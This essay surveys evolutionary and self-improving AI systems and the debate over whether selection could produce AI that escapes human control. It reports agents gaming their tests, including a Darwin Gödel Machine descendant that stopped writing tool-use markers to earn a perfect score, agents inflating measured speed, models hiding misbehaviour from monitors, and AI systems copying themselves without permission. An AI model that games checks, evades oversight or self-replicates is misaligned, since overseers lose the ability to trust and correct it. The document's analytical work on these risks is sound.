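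None of these cases needed cleverness, because selection kept whatever scored well on the test. A rigid tower of blocks, for example, can't plan to deceive anyone. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, takes that phrase from a critic who wrote in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, a perfect machine can be made without anyone knowing how to make it. That describes Thompson's circuit fairly well, although the critic found the idea absurd.

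Evolution can also do things that no clever designer would. In one experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, researchers let a population evolve its own mutation rate, expecting better results. Because most mutations are harmful, variants that mutated less did better in the short run, and the mutation rate fell to zero, leaving the population unable to adapt. The essay *The Wonder of Evolution* rejects the idea that evolution is a wonderful designer, and compares a person imitating it to a modern bacterium taking biochemistry lessons from the first replicator.

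Orgel's rule, that evolution is cleverer than you are, is still good advice for anyone who writes a test. Thompson's computer ran about 250,000 trials, including designs that an engineer would have dismissed as absurd, and nobody can check a scoring rule against that many possibilities in advance. But the rule is about how many designs a search tries and how few it rules out beforehand. A pile of falling blocks has already got round its designers' intentions, yet people who read the rule as a claim about intelligence may conclude that only a highly intelligent machine could do so.

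These reports weaken the reply that superhuman capability is too far off to matter, at least for the second sense of "outwit". They give much less support to the warning itself, which is about machines that people can't correct.

### Brittle solutions and missing cases

Most of these solutions worked only in a narrow setting. A tall creature that scores by falling over gets no credit if the test makes creatures settle before it measures their movement, and a simulated swimmer that moves by exploiting rounding errors couldn't swim in real water. Bird and Layzell report that replacing the transistors in a typical evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

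Evolved systems are brittle partly because they are tested under constant conditions. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, and he proposed testing future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Conditions in an open environment would vary on their own, so the tricks that spread there would tend to be less brittle than the ones in these reports.

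The designers eventually discovered every trick described here, often by watching the creatures move or reading the output. This is only limited reassurance, because people could only send in accounts of tricks that someone had noticed. Discovering a trick also didn't always lead to a fix. After the carbon atoms piled up at one point, the physicists corrected their model, but evolution then produced another solution that violated physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

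The collection's ninety accounts don't establish how common such results are, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common, but their call for anecdotes would have attracted surprises even if they were rare. They suggest surveying researchers. The true number could also be higher than the collection suggests, since researchers usually fix an embarrassing bug and publish only the experiment that worked.

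The reports also don't show what more capable systems would do. The systems they describe consisted of ten transistors, a hundred logic cells, some simulated blocks or short programs. A more capable system might find loopholes that these could not, and might be harder to catch. It might also understand what its designers meant, which no evolved circuit could, but experiments have found that some current AI agents exploit their tests too. Understanding the designers' intention would help only if training or selection also rewarded acting on it.

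## Experiments with learning agents and evolving AI code

Most of the evolved systems described so far had very small brains or very little to discover. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed to remedy both with what he called AI-generating algorithms. Most AI research, he wrote, follows a manual path, in which people invent the components of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will eventually fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead search for the network's layout, its learning rule, and the environments in which it learns. Clune's main argument was that learned components had repeatedly replaced handmade ones, such as the visual features that programmers once wrote for recognising images. His search for environments is close to Hillis's plan for evolving boxes.

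Anyone who builds such a system needs to know whether it is still producing anything new. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a formal test. An observer studies the things a system produces, which could be designs, programs or trained agents, up to time *t*. The observer then predicts the one that the system will produce at a later time *T*. If ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the expected error of that prediction, the system is open-ended for that observer when two conditions hold:

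- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnability.** Whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Studying the system for longer makes any given future product easier to predict.

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns all there is to know about the noise. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels fails the second, because the earlier channels give no clue to the next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets both conditions for human players. It kept finding winning moves that professionals would not have expected, and people who studied its play got better at beating it.

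The definition is easier to meet than it seems. Take a counter that starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each toss of a coin. The best guess of its value at time *T* is the value the observer last saw, at time *t*, and the expected squared error of that guess is *T* − *t*. The error grows as *T* increases and shrinks as *t* approaches *T*, so the counter is open-ended even though it does nothing interesting. Hughes and colleagues leave the observer to choose an error measure that captures what is interesting, so the old difficulty about "interesting" novelty now lies in choosing that measure.

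### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues claim that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness, if "superhuman" means doing a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Making discoveries is one of those tasks, and there is always more to discover. A language model trained once on a fixed collection of text can't be open-ended for an observer who has learned to predict that collection. They also doubt that anyone could efficiently collect texts in advance that would teach a model to discover things, since people seldom record in full how ideas and inventions came about. The system would have to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

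The word "essential" is too strong, because a program that did every intellectual task better than any person would be superhuman even if it never improved again. A chess program that nobody updates can still beat the world champion. Developers also retrain their models on new data, so the data is less fixed than the argument assumes, as Hughes and colleagues concede.

The learnability condition is a bigger problem. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that if a machine's work became too complicated for people to follow, it would stop being open-ended for human observers. Yet the warning is about a machine that its makers can no longer follow. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't single out evolution, because the definition covers any process that produces novelty. Their first example, AlphaGo, improved by playing against itself while gradient descent adjusted its connections.

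### Walkers, hiders and seekers

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, evolves environments together with the agents that learn in them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers, each controlled by a small neural network. The environments are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground. POET begins with flat ground and one walker, and then repeats three operations:

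1. It mutates existing courses and discards any new course that is far too easy or far too hard for the current walkers.
2. It trains each walker on its own course, by trying many small random changes to the network and moving its connection strengths towards the ones that score well.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if a visitor does better.

Wang and colleagues then used the same method to train new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had created and solved, but the new walkers failed. Some stopped in front of a wide gap, because standing still scored better than falling in. Training walkers on a planned series of easier courses leading up to the hardest ones also failed. POET's walkers had often learned a useful skill on another course that nobody would have thought to train them on.

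This is some of the best evidence that changing surroundings can take a learning machine further than direct training on the goal. The comparison covers only one training method, though, and doesn't show what an engineer who set out to build a walker could have achieved. POET can also make only one kind of obstacle course, so, as Hughes and colleagues point out, it must level off once its walkers can cross every terrain that its settings can describe. A 2020 version used a neural network to draw the terrain, which allowed far more varied shapes. It kept producing new solvable courses for longer, but its agents still only walked.

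Other agents can also supply the changing challenge. In an experiment that OpenAI published in 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues put two small teams in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers scored the reverse. Agents could lock objects so that the other team could not move them. Nobody rewarded them for touching the objects at all. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, and they passed through six stages:

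| New strategy | Games played, approximately |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build a shelter from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb in with a ramp | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps out of reach first | 110 million |
| Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before hiding | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents could ride on a box only because the simulator let them push themselves along whether or not they were standing on the floor. They also found other flaws. Some hiders pushed ramps out of the room through the walls, and some seekers ran a ramp into a wall at an angle that threw the seekers into the air. These agents outwitted their designers in the second sense, as Sims's swimmers had, but in a world that their opponents had been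 making more demanding.

Once the hiders lock everything, the seekers have nothing left to use, and OpenAI reported no seventh stage. The agents also learned rather specific skills. When Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tests of memory and building, they did better than agents with no hide-and-seek experience on only three.

### Billions of tasks

DeepMind tried to avoid such ceilings by making the world much larger. In XLand, which it described in 2021, a program generates three-dimensional landscapes and games to play in them, such as hiding from another player or bringing a yellow ball to a blue floor. Each agent in the last of five generations trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, covering about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

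Of the systems described here, XLand comes closest to the machine in the warning, because its agents were neural networks that learned while they also evolved. DeepMind trained a population of agents at the same time, occasionally replacing a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and altering the settings that controlled the copy's tasks. The population therefore had variation, heredity and selection as well as gradient training. The final agents could make progress on nearly all of a set of human-designed games kept out of training, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. They often did so by crude trial and error, moving objects around until something rewarding happened.

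AdA, the successor from 2023, had 25 billion possible tasks and a network with a memory of its recent attempts. It could work out the rules of an unfamiliar task in a few tries, about as fast as the people DeepMind compared it with. But Hughes and colleagues, who also work at DeepMind, say the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They estimate that with ten times the computation, AdA would almost certainly not be open-ended. Larger networks and more tasks let the agent cope with a wider range of environments, so both the environment and the network must change for progress to last.

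DeepMind has since turned to neural networks that generate the worlds. Its Genie models turn a prompt into an interactive scene. In 2025, DeepMind had SIMA 2, an agent built on its language model Gemini, practise in such scenes while Gemini suggested tasks and scored the results. This removes the fixed list of terrains or rules, but the scoring now depends on a trained network, and an agent could learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

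### Evolving code with a language model

Since 2023 much of the work has moved from simulated bodies to program code. The method is a loop:

1. A program picks one or more earlier programs from an archive.
2. A language model reads them, often with their scores, and writes a changed version.
3. An automatic test runs the new version and scores it.
4. The archive keeps it if it scores well or differs usefully from what is already there.

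A language model's changes break far fewer programs than the random mutations that worried Ray, because the model has learned which changes make sense from an enormous amount of human-written code. The people who wrote that code therefore contribute to every mutation the model makes.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for this general case was to apply Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice, which takes 49 (7 × 7). On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity, and it shortened the training of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve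 itself runs on, by 1 per cent by speeding up a calculation used in that training.

AlphaEvolve clearly outwitted people in this first sense, by outperforming them at a task. It is less clear whether evolution explains its success. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve did worse on two test problems when it could not build on its earlier programs. But Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave much simpler methods the same budget as a full evolutionary system and found little difference in performance.

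The study used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, because AlphaEvolve is not public. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem. The simplest method asked a language model for many separate programs and took the best. It equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second method showed the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and asked for more. It equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. The second method has variation and heredity but hardly any selection until the end.

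The exception was the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, while the simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so evolution may still have an advantage in longer searches.

The choice of what to search made a bigger difference than the choice of method. For one inequality, every method, including AlphaEvolve, improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem themselves so that the search covered more functions, and all the methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints from people also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found a particular circle packing in all three runs when its instructions included expert advice, and in one of three runs without it.

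On competition mathematics, Gideoni and colleagues found that the automatically designed procedures did worse on fresh questions than a human-written rule that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The searches had picked procedures that happened to score well in a noisy test. By contrast, problems with an exact test now look almost routine. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system, using several different language models, beat AlphaEvolve's total of 2.93794 on a circle-packing problem. With a small free model, it reached 2.93957 after some extra rounds. The gain is less than a tenth of a per cent, about what one would expect near the maximum possible total.

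### An agent that rewrites itself

AlphaEvolve changes other programs but not itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the loop to the agent that does the rewriting in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

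The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent receives a proposal based on one of its failures and rewrites its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent then attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

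After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, where the first had solved 20 per cent. It had acquired better editing tools and a habit of making several attempts and choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one part or another. The second benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages:

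| Version | Which agent produces the next one | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent only | The current best | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No open-ended exploration | The latest that works | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification | The first agent rewrites all the others | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The drop to 23 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of open-ended exploration, because that version also lost selection. Each working agent replaced its parent, whether it was better or worse. The fairer comparison is with the version that always built on the current best agent, which reached 39.7 per cent. That SWE-bench comparison rests on one run of each version. Polyglot gives better evidence, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, against 30 per cent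 for the version that used only the best agent.

Zhang and colleagues found that the best agent performed about as well as the leading open-source human-designed agent on SWE-bench, and far better than Aider, a popular open-source agent, on Polyglot. It performed worse than the best commercial agents. These comparisons used the same tasks but not the same cost. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

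### Where the improvement came from

Language models could make evolution much faster if they worked out why an agent had failed and fixed the cause. Rong He tested this on the Darwin Gödel Machine's published records (*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, 2026), using a method adapted from a classic experiment on whether bacteria mutate in response to what threatens them.

The system randomly picks one of the parent agent's failures to prompt each change. If the change is aimed at that failure, the new agent should repair it more often than the parent's other failures. Across 145 changes, the new agent repaired the chosen failure 12 times, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points. The result gives no evidence that the changes were aimed at the chosen failures, but they could still have been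 useful, since the proposals were supposed to be general.

The average change on SWE-bench raised the score by only 1.1 points. A typical one repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. What made progress possible was the variation around that average, which had a real standard deviation of about 6.4 points, and the fact that offspring inherited most of their parents' advantage. Suppose that changes are worth nothing on average, and that the system makes ten and keeps the best. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is

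1.54 × 6.4 ≈ 10 points.

Three such rounds would take an agent from 20 to about 50 per cent. Rong He simulated the actual system more carefully, with noisy tests and changes that had no effect on average. The median best score was 51 per cent, and nine runs out of ten fell between 37 and 65. Selecting among undirected changes is therefore enough to explain the result, though other explanations remain possible. The range is also wide enough that the difference between 50 and 39.7 per cent, each from a single run, could be luck.

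Self-modification helped. Agents that rewrote themselves produced a working agent in nearly half of their attempts, compared with a third when the first agent rewrote all the others. The first agent's success rate fell as its descendants became less like it. But Rong He found no sign that better agents made better changes, which accelerating self-improvement would require.

Changes can be aimed at a specific error. In a separate experiment, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. The revision fixed that question in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. But the average score fell by 19 points, because the revisions also spoiled nearly a third of the answers that had been right, often by disturbing a line about length and format. When Rong He planted wrong rules in the instructions, so that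 many failures had one cause, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points. Revising in response to errors is therefore useful to the extent that the errors share a cause the editor can find.

### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to work on a fault in the language model. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run with passing results. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent that never imitated a tool and used tools in every call would score 2.

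One descendant scored 1.67 by honest means, such as removing invented output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its ancestry, because it had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model still invented results, but it had no markers to imitate, so the check found nothing.

This outwits the designers in the second sense. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and reported that such tricks were more common when the code was visible. A person reading the code change could see what had happened. Unlike the falling towers, the system that removed the markers had been given the instruction and could read English, so understanding what the designers asked for was not enough to prevent the trick as long as selection rewarded only the score.

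### Evolved and human-designed agents at the same cost

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the strongest comparison with human designers in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. They work at Weco AI, which makes research agents, and tested their own product. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target or improving an algorithm. One agent proposes a rewrite of another's code. The rewritten agent then works on a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed dollar budget for each. It sees one score while it works, and a separate hidden score determines whether it replaces the current best.

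Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the hidden grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own agent, which took people two years to build, scored 0.749 under the same rules. Two other runs accepted only two and four rewrites. Since the system picks the highest grades, some of the final figure is luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also used four outside benchmarks that played no part in the selection. The final agent equalled or beat the human-designed one on all four, including one about weather forecasting, which resembled none of the original tasks.

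With the accepted changes, the final agent divided its effort among several strategies instead of always refining its best attempt, and it gave the language model short summaries instead of the whole history. On two of the benchmarks, the summaries cut the typical prompt to about a fiftieth of its former length, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

Here evolution beat a good human design at equal running cost, though the comparison leaves out the cost of finding the winner. People also contributed a lot to the result. The starting agent was a simplified version of Weco's earlier work, and the human-designed agent proposed the rewrites. AIDE² edits only the current best agent, as did the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench, and AIDE²'s tasks never change. The result is therefore evidence for selective breeding with good tests, and has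 little bearing on open environments.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured cheating on a new kind of task, in which agents write code to speed up calculations and can inflate their measured speed. The first agent cheated in 21 of 38 cases (55 per cent), the final one in 12 (32 per cent) and the human-designed one in 15 (39 per cent). The improvement over the first agent is fairly large, but the lead over the human design is three cases. The hidden score may have helped, because inflating the visible score brought an agent no reward. The system also found that one task's scoring program crashed if a single test failed, and it wrote a patch. The patch was helpful, but an agent that can alter its own scoring could also do so for worse reasons.

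### Whether improvement feeds on itself

If each improved agent were better at improving agents, progress could accelerate. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by letting an evolved agent take over the job of proposing rewrites. They ran the evolved agent and the human-designed agent three times each, for 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, but they call the result inconclusive, and more runs were too expensive.

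Other successors of the Darwin Gödel Machine change what it had kept fixed. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), picks parents by their descendants' performance instead of their own scores. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Hyperagents go furthest, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), because they evolve both the part that does the tasks and the part that proposes improvements. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "recursive development" for systems that alter how they generate, judge or admit later changes. Many current systems keep their improvements without altering any of these processes.

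The test is the other fixed part. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, explains that an agent's progress slows or stops once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, and announces a method meant to avoid this. Some researchers now let the tests evolve together with the agents. That would bring their method closer to an open environment, but an evolving test can drift away from what people wanted, and Lo and Zhao's model suggests that faster search would then do more harm.

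For now, people write the original tests and start the runs, so these systems fit the breeder scenario. Evolution in the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² changes the code around a language model but not the brain-like part, the model itself, whose connection strengths stay as gradient training left them. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting agents rewrite the training program too, but did not try it because of the cost. When they switched to a newer version of Claude, their evolved agent rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench without further evolution, while the original agent solved 19 per cent with the same model. On Polyglot, the evolved code added only about one percentage point with either version of Claude. The benefit of evolved code therefore depends heavily on the trained model and the task.

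## AI systems in use: whether selection has left human control

Companies release AI systems, users copy and modify them, and some versions spread much further than others. This meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution, so AI in everyday use already evolves in a minimal sense. Researchers disagree about whether people still control the process and how much safety that control provides.

### Competition among developers

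Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will gradually take control away from people. He reasoned that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competing companies and governments weaken their safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

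Dan Hendrycks's paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" describes a scenario in which companies give their AI agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it sometimes earns more, and other companies copy it. Dishonest agents can spread this way even if nobody wants them. In the scenario, companies also stop checking an agent's work once it has gone months without needing correction. They then give it vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire.

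Hendrycks supports the move from biology to software with the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next and mentions no genes:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of differences between originals and their copies.

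Suppose 10 of 100 agents evade their owners' checks and leave three copies each, while the other 90 leave one copy each. The average is 1.2 copies per agent, and evasive agents make up 30 of the next 120, so their share rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The first term accounts for this rise of 15 percentage points. If the developers then retrain half of the evasive copies to comply with the checks, the second term is −12.5 points, and the share ends at 12.5 per cent.

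The equation also holds if *z* stands for obedience and customers do the copying. It shows that AI can evolve, but whether selfish AI will spread depends entirely on which agents are copied most.

Hendrycks also uses "selfish" very broadly, for any behaviour that spreads an AI system's information at the expense of people, with or without intent. He says that an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on his paper, also includes AI systems that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable successors. The same standard would cover spreadsheets, which took over work from bookkeepers. Systems that are selfish in this sense could spread widely without resisting their owners.

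### Breeding, and what breeders want

Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two ways. Hendrycks shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which apply to selective breeding as well as to selection in the wild. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, such as male lions that kill their rivals' cubs. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding.

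Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI a clearer case of domestication, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI developed it, not because GPT-4 competed and reproduced in the wild.

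By the same criterion, a domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for killing, much as people have bred some dogs for viciousness, and the result would depend on what the breeders wanted.

Hendrycks could answer that in a competitive market nobody gets what they want. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition has made flying safer because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's poor security and led to legal settlements that helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

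This is a good reply when the harm falls on the buyer, as it does when a passenger chooses a dangerous airline. But a company that buys an unscrupulous agent may profit while its competitors or the public are harmed. The market then rewards the behaviour unless courts and regulators find out about it and make the company pay. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its makers don't understand how it works. They note that breeders knew nothing about DNA either and still got the animals they wanted, although plant breeders occasionally produced a poisonous potato.

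An intelligent system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich find this argument close to circular, because a system must already be selfish to have selfish motives to hide. They also argue, correctly, that the deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over many generations without the designers stopping it. But the charge of circularity fails for simpler kinds of evasion. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during his test, even though they had no motives to hide.

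### Breeding for intelligence

In an April 2026 paper, Müller and colleagues accept that breeding differs from uncontrolled selection, but they think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding sheep for better wool doesn't make them better at escaping, but developers breed AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that thousands of years of breeding have made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence should make it better at deceiving people. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) notes that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

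In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, another version of his Quillette essay of May 2026, Boudry responds with the example of chess programs. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and those that can beat any grandmaster are as easy to switch off as the weak ones were. He concludes that a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, and would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

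Chess programs have become better at chess without becoming harder to control, because all they can do is choose moves. Developers now select agents for their skill at writing software, operating computers and pursuing a goal for hours without help. Those skills are useful for evading control whether or not the agent has any desire to dominate, so the chess example is much weaker evidence that agents will stay controllable as they improve.

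The two sides also disagree about who the breeders are. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that Boudry and Friederich had assumed selection was centrally controlled, whereas anybody can copy and alter an openly published model. A company may select for obedience, but a platform may then select for whatever keeps users' attention, and a criminal may select for skill at attacks. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still selection by people. Medieval farmers and dog owners had no central breeding programme, and their varied preferences produced many kinds of dog instead of one dominant kind. He argues that if a criminal breeds a malicious AI, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions.

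Selection among AI systems in use isn't blind, but directed selection can still produce traits that nobody chose. Darwin described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people who keep their best animals change the breed without planning to. Similarly, if a platform keeps whichever chatbot holds users' attention longest, it may get one that makes users dependent on it, even if nobody at the company wants that.

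Boudry also thinks developers select against deception, because they retrain models that deceive people. That applies only to deception they notice.

### Controls that favour escape

The warning becomes more serious if some AI systems start copying themselves without supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any imperfect attempt to control them will then select most strongly for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and considers it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose.

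The weaker the control, the more chances a program has to evolve a way around it. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are loose, and defenders delete so many that each copy leaves an average of only 0.5 new copies. The program then makes 500 new copies, then 250, and so on, for a total of about 1,000 before it dies out. If one new copy in 10,000 has a change that defeats the defence, the chance that at least one such copy appears is about 10 per cent. If the defenders are less effective and each copy leaves an average of 0.95 new copies, the program makes about 19,000 before it dies out, and the chance rises to about 85 per cent.

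So control has to work quickly, but it doesn't have to be perfect, contrary to what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest. Smallpox was eradicated even though vaccination never reached everybody. The calculation also assumes that copies vary.

Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and the software that detects them have competed for decades without a permanent winner, and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He thinks only an AI that improved too quickly for anyone to respond could threaten human existence. The parasite comparison is the weaker part of this argument, because a parasite generally needs its host. The HUN-REN statement instead describes competition in which a self-copying system diverts resources that people need. Boudry notes that early humans did drive large animals to extinction, but he expects feral AI to face well-behaved AI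 working for people. That would help only if the well-behaved AI were at least roughly as capable as the feral AI and people could trust it.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry repeated his main objection in a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to Müller and colleagues' reply, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. They answered with one argument about testing and another about copying.

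Breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, while a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but it applies equally to AI developed without breeding.

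They also wrote that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had broken into other machines to make unauthorised copies. They conceded that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution". But such copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, and so could deception, whether it came from evolution or ordinary training.

This changes the order of events in the original warning, in which evolution produces a machine that outwits its makers. Here, training produces a machine that can escape them, and evolution starts only afterwards. The modest results of evolution experiments don't rule this out, because it doesn't require open-ended evolution to have achieved anything beforehand.

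Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had also warned of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI, comparing it to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus descended from viruses that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. The three replied that their point was that people already knew before the pandemic the routes by which such diseases arise, and could have regulated them more strictly.

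Neither side had said how anyone would recognise the change from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh proposed that regulators assess five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- **Copying.** It can start new instances of itself.
- **Heredity.** Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- **Variation.** It can rewrite, retrain or combine them.
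- **Selection.** Rewards, popularity, profit, survival or success at evasion determine which versions continue.
- **Access.** It can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

They would also require developers to record each system's ancestry and to meet certain conditions before release, such as testing whether the system accepts being shut down and banning it from acquiring cloud computers by itself. An inspector could check these rules, but they don't specify how much variation or copying is dangerous, which a measurable threshold would have to do.

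### Dependence on people

People might also keep their influence because AI systems need them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model competing families of AI whose members can either help people or devote all their resources to copying themselves. A member that helps people copies itself less. But members of a family share software and hardware, so one fault can disable them all, and people may repair the helpful ones first.

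An example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal generation, selfish members leave three copies and helpful ones leave two. In one generation out of ten, a fault disables the whole family and people restore only the helpful members. If a fraction *f* of the family helps, its long-run growth rate is

0.9 × ln(3 − *f*) + 0.1 × ln *f*,

which is highest when *f* is 0.3. Selection therefore favours families in which 30 per cent of the members help people, although helping never increases the number of copies in a normal generation. If people mistakenly restore selfish members more than a quarter as often as helpful ones, the best value of *f* falls to zero. Selfish members that could restore themselves that often would have the same effect.

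Lo and Zhao also find that a weak penalty leaves selfish behaviour advantageous, while a very strong one makes evading detection worth the effort. They cite a 2025 experiment at OpenAI in which developers penalised models for revealing misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide the misbehaviour. When people stop enforcing the rules, good behaviour gradually disappears unless helping people still brings some advantage.

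The model assumes that AI families already copy themselves, vary and compete, so finding out whether present systems do requires observing them.

### Four decades of computer viruses

In November 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026), it reached some 6,000 machines within a day, about a tenth of the internet. Since then, many viruses and worms have copied themselves against the wishes of the computers' owners.

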